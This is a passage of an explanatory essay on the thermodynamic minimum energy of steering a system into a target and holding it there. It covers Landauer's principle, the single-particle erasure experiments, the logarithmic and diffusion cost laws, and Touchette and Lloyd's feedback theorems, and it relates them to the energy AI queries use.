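# Thermodynamic steering costs and the energy AI systems actually use

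## What is steering, and why does physics put a price on it?

Steering means moving a system from many possible starting states into a small set of target states and keeping it there despite disturbances. A thermostat steers the temperature of a room, and a building crew steers a pile of timber into the shape of a house. The second law of thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for any such act, called the steering floor, whatever device performs it.

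Erasing one bit of memory at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. A query to a large language model uses about a thousand joules, based on the company figures of 0.24 to 0.34 watt-hours listed in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026). That is enough energy to erase more than 10²³ bits at the theoretical minimum.

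It is not obvious whether the physics of steering requires the thousand joules or the machinery is just inefficient. If physics requires that much energy, harder goals might need ever more of it. That would bear on instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals all give a system reason to acquire resources. Better machinery could reduce the energy use if the machinery is responsible for it.

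### Entropy, bits and nats

Entropy counts the detailed states that a system could be in, consistent with some coarser description of it. When there are W such states, all equally likely, the entropy is

S = k ln W,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. When the states have unequal probabilities pᵢ, the formula becomes S = −k Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Ludwig Boltzmann and J. Willard Gibbs worked this out for heat and gases in the 1870s. Claude Shannon arrived at the same expression, without the k, for messages in the 1940s.

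Without the k, entropy is a plain number, and its unit depends on the logarithm. Logarithms to base 2 give bits. A tossed fair coin that nobody has looked at has one bit of entropy. Natural logarithms give nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A well-shuffled pack of cards could be in any of 52! (roughly 8 × 10⁶⁷) orders, so it has an entropy of 226 bits, or 156 nats.

Heat Q that flows into surroundings at absolute temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. Moving one nat of entropy into the surroundings as heat therefore takes at least kT of energy, and moving one bit takes at least kT ln 2. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, kT is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules, about the energy a single molecule gets from random collisions with its neighbours.

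### Landauer's principle

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed in 1961 that losing information releases a minimum amount of heat. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) derives this minimum for a memory made of one particle that can sit in either of two wells separated by a barrier. The left well stands for 0 and the right well for 1. Before erasure, the particle is in each well with probability 1/2, so the memory's entropy is k ln 2. Resetting the memory to 0 puts the particle in the left well wherever it began, which leaves only one possible state and reduces the entropy to zero. Total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2 of entropy and therefore absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat. That amount, 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin, is the Landauer floor.

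A less reliable reset takes less energy. If the particle ends up on the left only with probability p, the minimum energy is kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]. This is about 0.19 kT for p = 0.8, and zero for p = 1/2, because the operation has then achieved nothing. The minimum depends on how much entropy is removed, not on the number of operations.

In Landauer's principle, "erasure" includes any step at which two different earlier states lead to the same later state, not just wiping a disk. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, shows this with a supposed counterexample by the philosophers John Earman and John Norton. It is a version of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary device that watches molecules and uses what it learns to turn heat into work. This demon checks which half of a box holds a single molecule, then runs one of two subroutines,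 "left" or "right", to let the molecule push outward and do work. Every step inside each subroutine can be reversible, so the demon seems to gain work without erasing anything. Bennett points out that both subroutines return to the same opening instruction, which erases the record of which branch ran, and that this step uses up the work the demon gained.

Earman and Norton also object that Landauer's principle is not independent of the second law, so it cannot help to defend that law. Bennett thinks this objection has more merit, and largely concedes that the principle is a restatement of the second law. This dependence does not weaken the lower bound on steering, because anyone who accepts the second law must also accept the bound.

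Many computer operations have no minimum heat. Copying a value x onto a blank register y is the operation y := y + x, and y := y − x undoes it exactly, so different starting states never lead to the same result. This is also true of a measurement that moves a memory from a standard blank state into one of two records. According to Bennett, a programmer can rewrite any deterministic computation as a chain of reversible steps, provided that the program keeps a copy of its input. On suitable hardware, the heat per step then tends to zero as the machine runs more slowly. Ordinary computers instead overwrite bits whose values they could have worked out from other data. Bennett counts this as pure waste, because the surroundings gain entropy while the data had none to lose.

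### A test with one particle

Physicists could not test any of this for about fifty years because nobody could measure 10⁻²¹ joules of heat directly. They instead calculated the work from the recorded path of a particle and the known shape of the wells. The first test, in 2012, used a silica bead in water and a laser beam that switched quickly between two positions to make the wells. In a fuller account of the experiment, Bérut and colleagues reported heat of 0.72 kT in the limit of very slow erasure, compared with a predicted 0.693 kT, though the bead ended in the right place at most about 95 per cent of the time.

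*High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014) achieved complete erasure and added a control. The experimenters kept a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres across in a thin layer of water. Every 10 milliseconds, a computer located the particle in a camera image, and electrodes then pushed it with the force it would have felt at that spot in a real double well. The two wells lay 5 micrometres apart, separated by a barrier of 13 kT, high enough that the particle almost never hopped across by itself. To erase, the experimenters lowered the barrier, tilted the landscape to the right, raised the barrier and removed the tilt. Every particle finished on the right. The control run used the same sequence without the tilt, so a particle finished on either side at random, and both states were still possible at the end.

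Both procedures took less work the more slowly they ran. Extrapolating to infinitely slow cycles gives 0.71 ± 0.03 kT for erasure and 0.05 ± 0.03 kT for the control. Since the wells finish each cycle as they began, the work leaves as heat. The control makes the result persuasive because it used the same apparatus and nearly all the same manipulations, but it merged no states and took almost no work. The kT ln 2 limit applies to the average work. In single cycles the work sometimes fell below the limit, and it can even be negative when a random kick from the water pushes the particle in the right direction.

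Faster erasure takes more work. In that experiment, an erasure lasting 15 seconds, about the time the particle needs to drift from one well to the other, took about 1.4 kT more work than the slow limit. Lighter and faster devices can erase quickly with less extra work. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, use a vibrating cantilever as the memory. Its erasure comes within 1 per cent of the Landauer floor in roughly a fifth of a second, and the extra work is again inversely proportional to the time allowed.

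A review, *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), describes a bead in a lopsided double well for which erasure took less than kT ln 2 of work. This does not violate the second law, because the two wells differ in shape and so have different entropies. A bead that moves to a roomier well gains entropy there, which offsets part of the entropy the memory loses when the bit is erased.

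### From erasing to steering

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* provides the definition behind steering. Flint calls a physical system an optimizing system if it tends to move towards a small target set of configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and still does so after perturbations. The system includes both whatever does the steering and the thing steered. Flint's example is a building crew sealed in a chamber with food, a power source, materials and a blueprint. If someone pulls down a few walls, the crew rebuilds them. The system would leave its basin if the chamber were scrambled so badly that no crew survived.

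A bottle cap does not steer the water in a bottle. The water starts inside and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return.

A weakness of this definition is that a target's apparent size depends on which configurations one chooses to count. One could inflate the basin on paper by adding irrelevant variables that the system always sets to zero. In a physical system, each of those resets merges states and must release a minimum amount of heat, so counting physical states removes most of the freedom to inflate the basin this way.

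A more serious problem, which Flint addresses, is that a sealed chamber cannot steer forever. Its power source runs down, and everything inside eventually decays to a uniform gas. Flint suggests either assuming an outside power supply or defining the system only up to some finite time. Both are reasonable for a definition, but neither specifies how much power the supply must deliver.

### Where the entropy goes

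Steering brings many starting states to few final ones. An isolated system cannot do this as a whole, because the microscopic laws of physics are reversible, so two different complete states always lead to two different later states. Daniel C, in an essay on optimization and algorithmic thermodynamics, concludes that only part of the world can funnel in this way, while another part retains the difference. Suppose a crew can turn any of 1,000 arrangements of timber into one of 10 acceptable houses. On average, 100 starting arrangements lead to each house. Everything else, down to the motions of the air molecules, must then end up in about 100 different conditions for each house, because otherwise different starting states would lead to the same final state.

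Daniel C finds three ways a steering system can deal with the record of the starting state. It can release waste heat, which disperses the record into the motions of molecules, where nobody could read it. It can store the record in its own memory, as Maxwell's demon does when it notes where each molecule came from. Or it can use information it already has about the thing it steers. If there are two matching copies of some data, one can be used to clear the other without releasing heat, as in Bennett's y := y − x.

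The last two can avoid using energy for a single act of steering, but not for many acts in a row. A finite memory fills up, and clearing it for the next round takes kT ln 2 of energy for each random bit. Information about the target also has to be acquired, and recording it uses up blank memory, which is a limited resource, like a charged battery. A device that steers repeatedly with a memory of fixed size therefore has to get rid of every nat of entropy it removes from the target, and if the entropy leaves as heat, that takes at least kT of energy per nat.

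### Three costs that are easy to confuse

A steering system uses more electricity than the minimum energy that steering requires. Another of Flint's examples helps to show where the rest goes. A ball sits in a valley, and a robot must get it to the bottom even when a barrier blocks the ball's way.

If the valley is 10 metres long and the target is a strip one centimetre wide, the ball may start in any of 1,000 strips and has to finish in one. Counting only the ball's position, this removes about 10 bits, for which the steering floor at 300 kelvin is 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. If the robot has to lift a 100-gram ball over a barrier one centimetre high, it does about 0.01 joules of work, more than 10¹⁷ times the floor. This is actuation work, the physical work of carrying out an action. The robot also has to see the ball and decide what to do. A camera and processor drawing one watt use a joule every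 second, which counts as energy for the controller's computation.

The floor is a lower limit on the total energy used, so it isn't added to the energy for lifting the ball and for computation. Energy from either can count toward it, and so can the ball's own energy. With no robot and no barrier, the ball rolls down and settles because friction turns its potential energy into heat. A mechanism could recover the 0.01 joules as the ball comes down the far side, and reversible logic could in principle bring the energy used for computation close to zero, but no engineering can bring the total below the floor.

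Jun and colleagues counted energy the same way. Their figure of 0.71 kT covers the work done on the particle, but not the energy used by the computer, the camera or the laser that provided the lighting. The 5-milliwatt laser alone emits about 0.075 joules in a 15-second cycle, some 10¹⁹ times that work.

### What might the floor grow with?

The minimum energy for a single bit is settled. For a large task, or one that goes on for years, the minimum depends on which of two candidate quantities it grows with.

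One is target narrowness, defined as 1/f, where f is the share of possible states that count as success. In bits, it is log₂(1/f). Putting a shuffled pack of cards into one particular order means reaching one arrangement out of 52!, a narrowness of about 226 bits. If narrowness determines how much energy steering takes, more exacting goals take more energy.

The other is the disturbance entropy rate, which is how fast the system's entropy would start to rise if control stopped. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) proves that a controller holding a system in a steady state must receive information about it at least that fast. The paper's example is a particle held near one point in a fluid. If the controller released the particle, the range of places where it might be would begin to spread. The initial rate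 of that spread, measured in nats per second, is the minimum rate at which the controller must receive information for as long as it holds the particle in place.

Narrowness and disturbance can give very different estimates of the energy that steering requires. A sorted pack of cards in a closed drawer is in a very narrow target, but almost nothing disturbs it. A memory bit that noise flips a thousand times a second has the easiest target, one state out of two, but needs constant correction. Judged by narrowness, the cards require 226 times as much energy as the bit. If disturbance is the measure instead, keeping the cards sorted takes almost no energy, while the energy needed for the bit depends on how long it must be held.

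## How does the minimum cost of reaching a target grow as the target narrows?

Suppose a system is equally likely to start in any of N states of equal energy, and a fraction f of those states counts as the target. Steering the system into the target once takes at least kT ln(1/f) of energy. This minimum grows only logarithmically as the target narrows, so a target a million times narrower takes just 14 kT more, or 5.7 × 10⁻²⁰ joules at 300 kelvin. The energy needed to hold the system there against disturbances is separate and has a different minimum.

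### The logarithmic law

The law follows from counting states. The system's entropy is k ln N at the start. At the end the system is in one of fN states, so its entropy is at most k ln(fN), a drop of at least k ln(1/f). The entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, so they must absorb at least kT ln(1/f) of heat, as when a bit is erased. All the states have the same energy, so the energy for this heat can't come from the system and must be supplied from outside as work.

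The same answer follows from ordinary mechanics for a single gas molecule in a box. In a volume V, the molecule exerts an average pressure of kT/V on the walls. If a piston slowly compresses the volume to a fraction f of its original size at constant temperature, adding up pressure times change in volume gives work of kT ln(1/f). *Minimal Energy Cost of Thermodynamic Information Processing* (Sagawa and Ueda, 2008) uses this formula for a one-particle memory. Each successive halving of the volume takes the same work, kT ln 2, because the pressure is twice as high but the piston moves half as far.

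### One narrow target or many easy ones

Setting 100 random bits to one particular pattern means reaching one state out of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. At 300 kelvin, this takes at least 100 kT ln 2 of energy, or 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is about the energy of one photon of red light.

Slowly compressing a mole of gas, 6 × 10²³ molecules, to half its volume halves the number of states available to each molecule. At atmospheric pressure and 300 kelvin, the gas initially fills about 25 litres. Each molecule has an easy target, half of its possible states, and reaching it takes kT ln 2 of work. The total is 1.7 kilojoules, enough to lift a one-kilogram weight about 175 metres. That is 6 × 10²¹ times the minimum for the 100 bits.

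Both results come from the same formula. The shares of independent variables multiply, so the target for the whole gas is one in 2 to the power 6 × 10²³ of its states. The logarithm turns that product into a sum with one term for each molecule. The minimum energy is therefore logarithmic in the share of states but proportional to the number of variables that the steering controls. Making the target a million times narrower for one variable adds 14 kT, so doing it for every molecule in a mole adds about 34 kilojoules.

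Only independent variation adds to the minimum cost. *Role of Mutual Information in Entropy Production under Information Exchanges* (Sagawa and Ueda, 2013) uses the standard rule that the entropy of two variables together is the sum of their separate entropies minus their mutual information, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Two random bits that always match have one bit of entropy between them, so the minimum cost of resetting both is kT ln 2 rather than twice that. The atoms of a brick likewise move together when someone slides it along a table, so describing the brick's position takes only a few variables, not 10²⁵.

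### When the states differ in energy

Few real systems have states of equal energy. The general rule, which Ciampini, Wenzl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental nonequilibrium memory erasure beyond Landauer's bound*, derive from the first and second laws, is

W ≥ ΔU − TΔS,

where W is the average work, ΔU is the change in the system's average energy and ΔS is the change in its entropy. The combination U − TS is the free energy, so the minimum work is the increase in free energy. With equal energies ΔU is zero, and the rule reduces to kT ln(1/f).

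*Second law and Landauer principle far from equilibrium* (2011) splits this minimum into two parts. One is the change in free energy the system would have if it stayed in equilibrium. The other is kT times the change in relative entropy, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/πᵢ), which measures how far the actual probabilities pᵢ are from the equilibrium probabilities πᵢ. If a system starts in equilibrium and ends with the same energy levels, the least work needed to put it into a target is kT ln(1/π), where π, the chance of finding it in the target at equilibrium, replaces the simple share f.

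In a system with two states, the minimum work needed to reach the target state depends on the energy difference between them. If the target lies 10 kT below the other state, the system is almost certainly there already, and the minimum is 0.00005 kT. If the target lies 10 kT above, the minimum is 10 kT. Counting states alone would give 0.69 kT in both cases.

A system that starts out of equilibrium can even supply work. *Conservation Laws and Work Fluctuation Relations in Chemical Reaction Networks*, a 2018 analysis of free energy in chemistry, treats the relative entropy that a system loses on its way to equilibrium as the maximum work it could supply. Reaching a narrow target therefore sometimes takes no outside energy, as when the ball rolls to the bottom of its valley unaided.

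### Control without and with feedback

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved two theorems that specify what a controller has to find out about the system.

Let X be the system's state before control, X′ its state afterwards, and C the controller's action. H(X) is the entropy of X in bits, and the aim is to make the reduction ΔH = H(X) − H(X′) large. Each action is a fixed rule that gives the probability of each final state for each initial state. An action may rearrange the states, merge several into one, or, if it is noisy, scatter one into several.

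Open-loop control has no feedback, so the action C does not depend on the state X. A heater on a timer works this way. Closed-loop control uses feedback from a sensor, which links the action to the state. The mutual information I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C) measures the strength of this link, where H(X|C) is the uncertainty about X that remains once C is known. Without feedback, this information is zero.

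The theorem for control without feedback is that choosing among actions at random never removes more entropy than always using the best one. Mixing the outcomes of several actions gives a distribution whose entropy is at least the average of their separate entropies, and that average is at least as large as the smallest of them. Any entropy the best action removes must reappear in the controller and its environment, so the ordinary lower bound applies to it.

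The theorem for control with feedback is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open^max + I(X;C).

Here ΔH_open^max is the largest reduction that any available action can achieve without feedback. One bit of information about the system therefore allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, proves this in a few steps:

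1. Once the sensor has selected action c, the uncertainty about the initial state is H(X|c). The controller is now in the position of an open-loop controller facing that smaller uncertainty.
2. The action can remove at most ΔH_open^max, so H(X′|c) ≥ H(X|c) − ΔH_open^max. Averaging over the actions gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_open^max.
3. The entropy of X′ without knowledge of C is at least as large as the entropy with it, so H(X′) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_open^max. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the theorem.

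The maximum must be taken over every possible initial distribution, not just the actual one. Suppose a system has four equally likely states, numbered 0 to 3. One action sends 0 and 1 to 0 and leaves the others alone. A second sends 2 and 3 to 0, and moves 0 to 2 and 1 to 3. Without a sensor, either action removes half a bit of entropy. A sensor that reveals only which pair the system is in supplies one bit, and with it the controller can always reach state 0, which removes two bits. This is more than the sum of the half bit and the sensor's one bit. But if the system is already known to be in the pair that an action sends to 0, that action removes a full bit, so the theorem uses one bit as the maximum.

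Their own example is a controlled-NOT, an operation that flips one bit only when a second bit is 1. The first bit is the system, which starts as 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second is the controller. Neither flipping a bit nor leaving it alone merges any states, so ΔH_open^max is zero, and a controller without a sensor cannot make the bit more predictable. It can make the bit less predictable. If the bit is 90 per cent likely to be 0, flipping it with probability one half raises its entropy from 0.47 bits to 1 bit.

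With a perfect sensor, C equals X. The controller leaves a 0 alone and flips a 1, so the bit always ends as 0. The sensor gathers one bit of information and the system loses one bit of entropy, which is exactly the limit. If the sensor errs 10 per cent of the time, the final bit is wrong just as often, and the information gathered and the reduction in entropy are both 0.53 bits.

Controllers can also waste information. If the bit starts 90 per cent likely to be 0 and the same faulty sensor drives the flips, it is still 90 per cent likely to be 0 afterwards. The sensor gathers 0.21 bits of information, but the bit's entropy doesn't change. Touchette and Lloyd find a similar loss in controllers that measure a position and subtract the reading to bring the position to zero. When the sensor's random error is as large as the spread in position, subtracting the whole reading leaves the spread unchanged.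 Subtracting half the reading removes half a bit of entropy, which is all the information the sensor provides.

If a controller's actions only rearrange states, the theorem sets a minimum on how much it must sense to reach a narrow target. Reaching one state in 2¹⁰⁰, for example, takes at least 100 bits of information. Actions that merge states, such as letting a ball roll to the bottom of a bowl, can reach the same target without a sensor, but the actions themselves release heat. Neither the sensing minimum nor this heat includes the energy a controller spends searching for the right action.

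### Storing and erasing the information

After a perfect controlled-NOT, the controller holds a copy of the system's starting state. Clearing that copy for the next round takes kT ln 2 of energy, as much as resetting the system directly.

Sagawa and Ueda show that feedback lowers the minimum work on the system itself by kT times the mutual information in nats. For the controlled-NOT, the minimum falls from kT ln 2 to zero. Their earlier paper proves that measuring and later erasing the result together require work of at least kT times the mutual information. Feedback therefore moves the work into the controller without reducing the total.

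Neither measurement nor erasure has a minimum work requirement of its own. A lopsided memory like the bead's double well takes less work to erase, but Sagawa and Ueda use two boxes of unequal size to show that the work shifts to measurement. When the box for 0 takes up four-fifths of the total volume, erasing a random bit requires no work. But recording a 1 means squeezing the particle into the small box, so measurement requires kT ln 2 of work, averaged over both outcomes. With boxes of equal size, measurement requires no work and erasure requires kT ln 2.

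A controller that measures a system several times need not use extra energy for repeated information. Cao and Feito (2008), in *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems*, calculate the reduction in entropy over a series of control steps and find that each step contributes only the information that earlier steps had not already provided. In *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012), they also describe Wojciech Zurek's proposal that a controller compress its records before erasing them. Compression can in principle be done without using energy, so a controller that has recorded the same random bit a thousand times can reversibly undo 999 of the copies and then use kT ln 2 of energy to erase the last one.

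### The cost of speed

The minimum so far assumes unlimited time. For a particle whose motion friction dominates, reaching the target in a time τ takes at least

W ≥ ΔF + γD²/τ,

where ΔF is the increase in free energy, γ is the friction coefficient and D is a distance between the initial and final distributions. To find D, picture the distributions as two piles of sand and look for the way of reshaping one into the other that moves the grains least. D² is the average squared distance that a grain travels. Mathematicians call D the Wasserstein distance, and the search for the best plan is optimal transport, a problem that Gaspard Monge posed in 1781. For erasing a bit, the bound becomes kT ln 2 + c/t in *Realizing Information Erasure in Finite Time* (2018), with the constant c set by the distance.

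As the target narrows, the floor keeps rising but the extra term levels off. Suppose a particle that is equally likely to be anywhere along a line of length L is squeezed into a share f of the line at its centre. If every part of the distribution moves towards the centre and keeps its place in the order, the mean squared distance moved, D², is (1 − f)²L²/12. A target of one half gives L²/48, and a target of one thousandth gives almost L²/12, about four times as much. No narrower target can exceed L²/12, because no part of the distribution has to move further than the centre. The floor, however, continues to grow with ln(1/f). Controlling more variables raises both terms in proportion, since squared distances add up.

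A target usually allows many final distributions, and the one that takes the least work to reach sets the minimum. *Minimally dissipative multi-bit logical operations* (2025) therefore minimises the work over every distribution that counts as a successful erasure, then extends the approach to two-bit operations.

Oikawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Experimentally achieving minimal dissipation via thermodynamically optimal transport*, tested the bound with a silica particle half a micrometre across, held in water by a rapidly scanning laser beam. In one experiment they moved the particle's average position by 300 nanometres while halving the spread around it. The free energy rose by 0.680 kT, close to the 0.693 kT expected for an exact halving. Given the friction from Stokes's law, the speed term should be about 1.9 kT for a 50-millisecond move and about 0.19 kT for a 500-millisecond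 one. The measured work matched the minimum within the error bars when the position and spread changed at a uniform rate.

Two other procedures took more work. One changed the position and stiffness of the laser trap steadily, so the particle lagged behind. The other followed the best route but changed speed partway. Its extra work also fell as 1/τ, so that pattern alone does not show that a device has reached its minimum. When the experimenters erased a bit instead, the particle ended on the correct side 98.4 per cent of the time, again with the minimum work for the speed, and less accurate erasures took less work.

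The free-energy increase in the first experiment came entirely from narrowing the spread. Moving a particle without narrowing its distribution takes no work in the slow limit. *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (Tkachenko, 2025) applies the same reasoning to a neural network built as an elastic structure with a single stable state for each input. Switching slowly from one input to another shifts that state and dissipates nothing. At the fastest usable speed, switching dissipates at least about kT for each dimension of the widest layer. Writing the network's parameters still takes a few kT each, however slowly it is done.

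The bound does not carry over unchanged to devices with significant inertia, such as the vibrating cantilever that Barros and colleagues used.

### Approaching perfection

If a variable can take any value along a line, an exact point makes up a zero fraction of that line, so ln(1/f) is infinite, and so is the minimum energy needed to reach it. If a system has a finite number of states, the minimum is finite even when the target is a single state. For example, the minimum for resetting a bit perfectly would be kT ln 2. But Walther Nernst's form of the third law of thermodynamics rules out cooling anything to its lowest energy state with finite resources, and *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) points out that perfect erasure is the same task.

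Taranto, Bakhshinezhad and colleagues (2021), in *Landauer vs. Nernst*, reconcile the two laws by showing that energy, time or what they call control complexity has to be infinite, and that any one of the three is enough. Infinite control complexity means that the device interacts with a machine whose energy levels are so numerous and finely spaced that they approach a continuum. With infinite time or infinite complexity, the energy used can stay at the Landauer limit. If the device runs only on heat flowing from a hot body to a cold one, no amount of heat makes up for finite time and finite complexity.

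A nearly perfect reset takes much less energy than a perfect one. One way to reset a bit is to raise the energy of the unwanted state and let the bit settle into equilibrium with its surroundings, a method *Quantum Thermodynamics* (2024) describes for cooling in general. To leave a one-in-a-trillion chance of failure, the unwanted state has to end up 27.6 kT above the other. Raising it suddenly takes 13.8 kT on average, because the bit is in that state half the time. This is 20 times the Landauer floor of kT ln 2, but still under 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Raising it slowly takes almost exactly kT ln 2, because the bit has mostly left the unwanted state before that state's energy gets high.

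A narrower target also increases the minimum time needed to reach it. *Time-Cost-Error Trade-Off Relation in Thermodynamics* (Van Vu and Saito, 2024) proves that, for systems that jump at random between discrete states, the probability of failure after a time τ is at least its initial value multiplied by e^(−τC). C is the fastest rate at which the system can leave an unwanted state for the target, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that grows with the entropy produced per jump. Cutting the failure probability from one half to one in a trillion requires τC to be at least about 27. If the fastest rate is a billion jumps per second, this takes at least about 27 nanoseconds, however much energy the device uses. Each further thousandfold cut in the failure probability adds about 7 nanoseconds to that minimum.

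Van Vu and Saito note an exception. Sliding a partition from one wall of a box to the middle confines a particle to one half with certainty, in finite time, because the partition removes the other half from the space the particle can reach. This requires a partition that the particle can never cross, but a real barrier has a finite height, and a particle in a warm fluid will occasionally get over it.

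## What sets the minimum cost of holding a target against disturbances?

For a system whose states all have the same energy, the minimum power needed to hold a target is kT times the disturbance entropy rate, the rate at which the system's entropy would start to rise if control stopped. How much a stricter target raises this rate depends on the disturbance. If the system jumps at random between states, the minimum grows with the logarithm of the reliability required. If it diffuses, the minimum grows as the inverse square of the target's width. If it is unstable but free of noise, the width has no effect. In many cases a fixed structure, such as a barrier or a spring, can hold the target instead, which reduces the minimum power to zero or close to it.

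### Random jumps

*Minimum energetic cost to maintain a target nonequilibrium state* (Horowitz, Zhou and England, 2017) derives the minimum for systems that jump between discrete states. It starts with a system that has only two states, a target and a fault. The example is a pair of proteins that work when apart but tend to clump together. Without help, the pair clumps at an exit rate k and separates at a rate k′. A cell adds a second route back to the target, in which a helper protein uses fuel to pull the pair apart.

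Let ε be the probability of finding the system in the fault state.

1. On the natural route, the system leaves the target k(1 − ε) times a second and returns k′ε times a second. The net outflow is J = k(1 − ε) − k′ε.
2. If ε is to stay constant, the fuel-driven route must carry the same net flow back.
3. A route with a flow a in one direction and b in the other produces entropy at a rate of (a − b) ln(a/b) nats per second, which is never negative.
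4. The driven route's contribution can approach zero if its jumps are so frequent in both directions that a and b almost match. The natural route's contribution depends only on k, k′ and ε, so the total is at least J ln[k(1 − ε)/k′ε].

When the two states have equal energy, k′ equals k and the minimum becomes k(1 − 2ε) ln[(1 − ε)/ε]. For small ε this is close to k ln(1/ε), where k is the exit rate and ε is the failure probability.

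Holding a bit that flips once a second at 99.9 per cent reliability takes at least 6.9 nats per second, or 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ watts at 300 kelvin. Raising the reliability to 99.9999 per cent makes failures a thousand times rarer and doubles the minimum to 13.8 nats per second, or 5.7 × 10⁻²⁰ watts.

Correcting one flip a second takes 6.9 nats per second, while resetting a random bit takes just 0.69 nats. The extra energy is needed to correct each flip promptly. A controller that reset the bit once a second would use about 0.69 nats per second, but the bit would be wrong more than a quarter of the time. To keep it right 99.9 per cent of the time, the controller has to correct each flip within about a millisecond. This requires identifying which of roughly a thousand milliseconds the flip happened in, which takes 10 bits, or 6.9 nats.

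A controller that checks the bit every two milliseconds can come close to this minimum if it compresses its readings before erasing them, as Zurek proposed. Nearly all of its 500 readings per second show no change, so together they contain only about 7.2 nats of information. Erasing the 500 bits uncompressed takes 347 nats, about 50 times the minimum.

Larger systems have more ways to fail. If any single flip in a pattern of 100 such bits counts as a failure, holding the pattern at 99.9 per cent requires holding each bit at about 99.999 per cent. This takes 11.5 nats per second per bit, or about 1,150 in total. Holding the pattern for 60 milliseconds therefore takes as much as reaching it once from a random start, which is 69 nats.

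If the target has a higher energy than the fault state, the system releases the difference as heat each time it falls out of the target, and the minimum power includes this heat. If the target is 10 kT higher, keeping the system there 99.9 per cent of the time against one exit per second takes about 16.9 kT per second, compared with 6.9 if the energies are equal. If the target is 10 kT lower, the system is there more than 99.99 per cent of the time by itself, so holding it at 99.9 per cent takes no power.

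Horowitz and colleagues found that, for a system with any number of states, the minimum dissipation equals the rate at which the system would produce entropy at the moment control stopped. They checked this on computer-generated networks of six states with random jump rates. As they allowed the driven jumps to become faster, the lowest achievable dissipation fell to the predicted minimum.

### Diffusion

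A particle in a fluid wanders away from a point in many tiny steps, so how often it leaves a target depends on the target's size. The minimum is easier to find from the disturbance entropy rate, which Leighton and colleagues proved is a lower limit on the controller's information rate.

The proof divides time into brief intervals. In each one, the controller shifts the system's state, and the disturbance then spreads out the distribution of states. In a steady state, control has to remove as much entropy as the disturbance adds. A shift of fixed size cannot narrow a distribution, so control removes no more entropy than the mutual information between the shift and the system's state, as in Touchette and Lloyd's limit on feedback. The controller's earlier shifts also carry information about the present state, but disturbances can only degrade that information, so it can't replace new information.

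Suppose the controller keeps a particle with diffusion coefficient D in a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ along a line. The entropy of a Gaussian is ln σ plus a constant. When control stops, diffusion adds 2Dt to the variance in a time t, so the entropy becomes ½ ln(σ² + 2Dt) plus the same constant. At t = 0 this rises at a rate of

D/σ² nats per second.

No other distribution with the same standard deviation σ has a lower rate. The rate varies as 1/σ² because a particle takes a time of about σ²/2D to diffuse a distance σ. A target ten times narrower therefore needs corrections a hundred times as often.

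A bead one micrometre across in water at 300 kelvin has a diffusion coefficient of about 5 × 10⁻¹³ square metres per second, according to the Stokes–Einstein formula. Holding it to 10 nanometres along one direction takes about 5,000 nats per second, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ watts. Holding it to 1 nanometre takes about 500,000 nats per second, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts. The law assumes that the bead's path is jagged at every scale, so it stops applying below about 0.2 nanometres, where the bead's inertia smooths the path.

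The same law applies to proteins that a cell keeps in one region without a membrane. Horowitz and colleagues calculated that confining a small protein, with a diffusion coefficient of 26 square micrometres per second, to a cube one micrometre wide takes at least about 3,000 kT per second. Supplying that power would require roughly 100 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, per second for each protein. The power is between 1 and 100 times the heat that fast-growing microbes release per protein, so it would add substantially to a cell's energy use. Halving the width of the cube would quadruple the minimum power.

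Bacteria face a similar problem when they swim towards food, because random collisions keep turning them off course. Leighton and colleagues calculated the maximum speed at which a cell can move towards food for a given information rate. The common strategy of swimming straight and then tumbling to a random new heading is markedly slower than this limit. They also proved that when information is scarce and a cell can sense only how directly it is heading up the food gradient, its best strategy is to reverse direction at a rate that depends on its heading, as some marine bacteria do.

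A controller can reach the information minimum exactly if the disturbance acts in the same way everywhere. To do so, it has to move the system as the disturbance would if time ran backwards, including some moves that look like mistakes. For the bit held at 99.9 per cent, the optimal controller corrects a wrong bit in about a millisecond on average, but also flips a correct bit to the wrong value about once every 17 minutes.

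A spring that pulls the particle towards the target reduces the information the controller needs. If the spring alone would shrink the particle's displacement at a rate κ, the disturbance entropy rate is D/σ² − κ. This rate is zero when σ² = D/κ, the spread the particle would have on the spring with no controller. For a wider target the rate is negative, and Leighton and colleagues show that the best controller then needs no information.

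### Deterministic instability

A pendulum balanced upside down falls over even without noise, because any small error in its angle grows. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum information rate needed to keep it upright. Nair, Evans and colleagues prove the theorem in *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems* by comparing how fast uncertainty grows with how fast messages reduce it.

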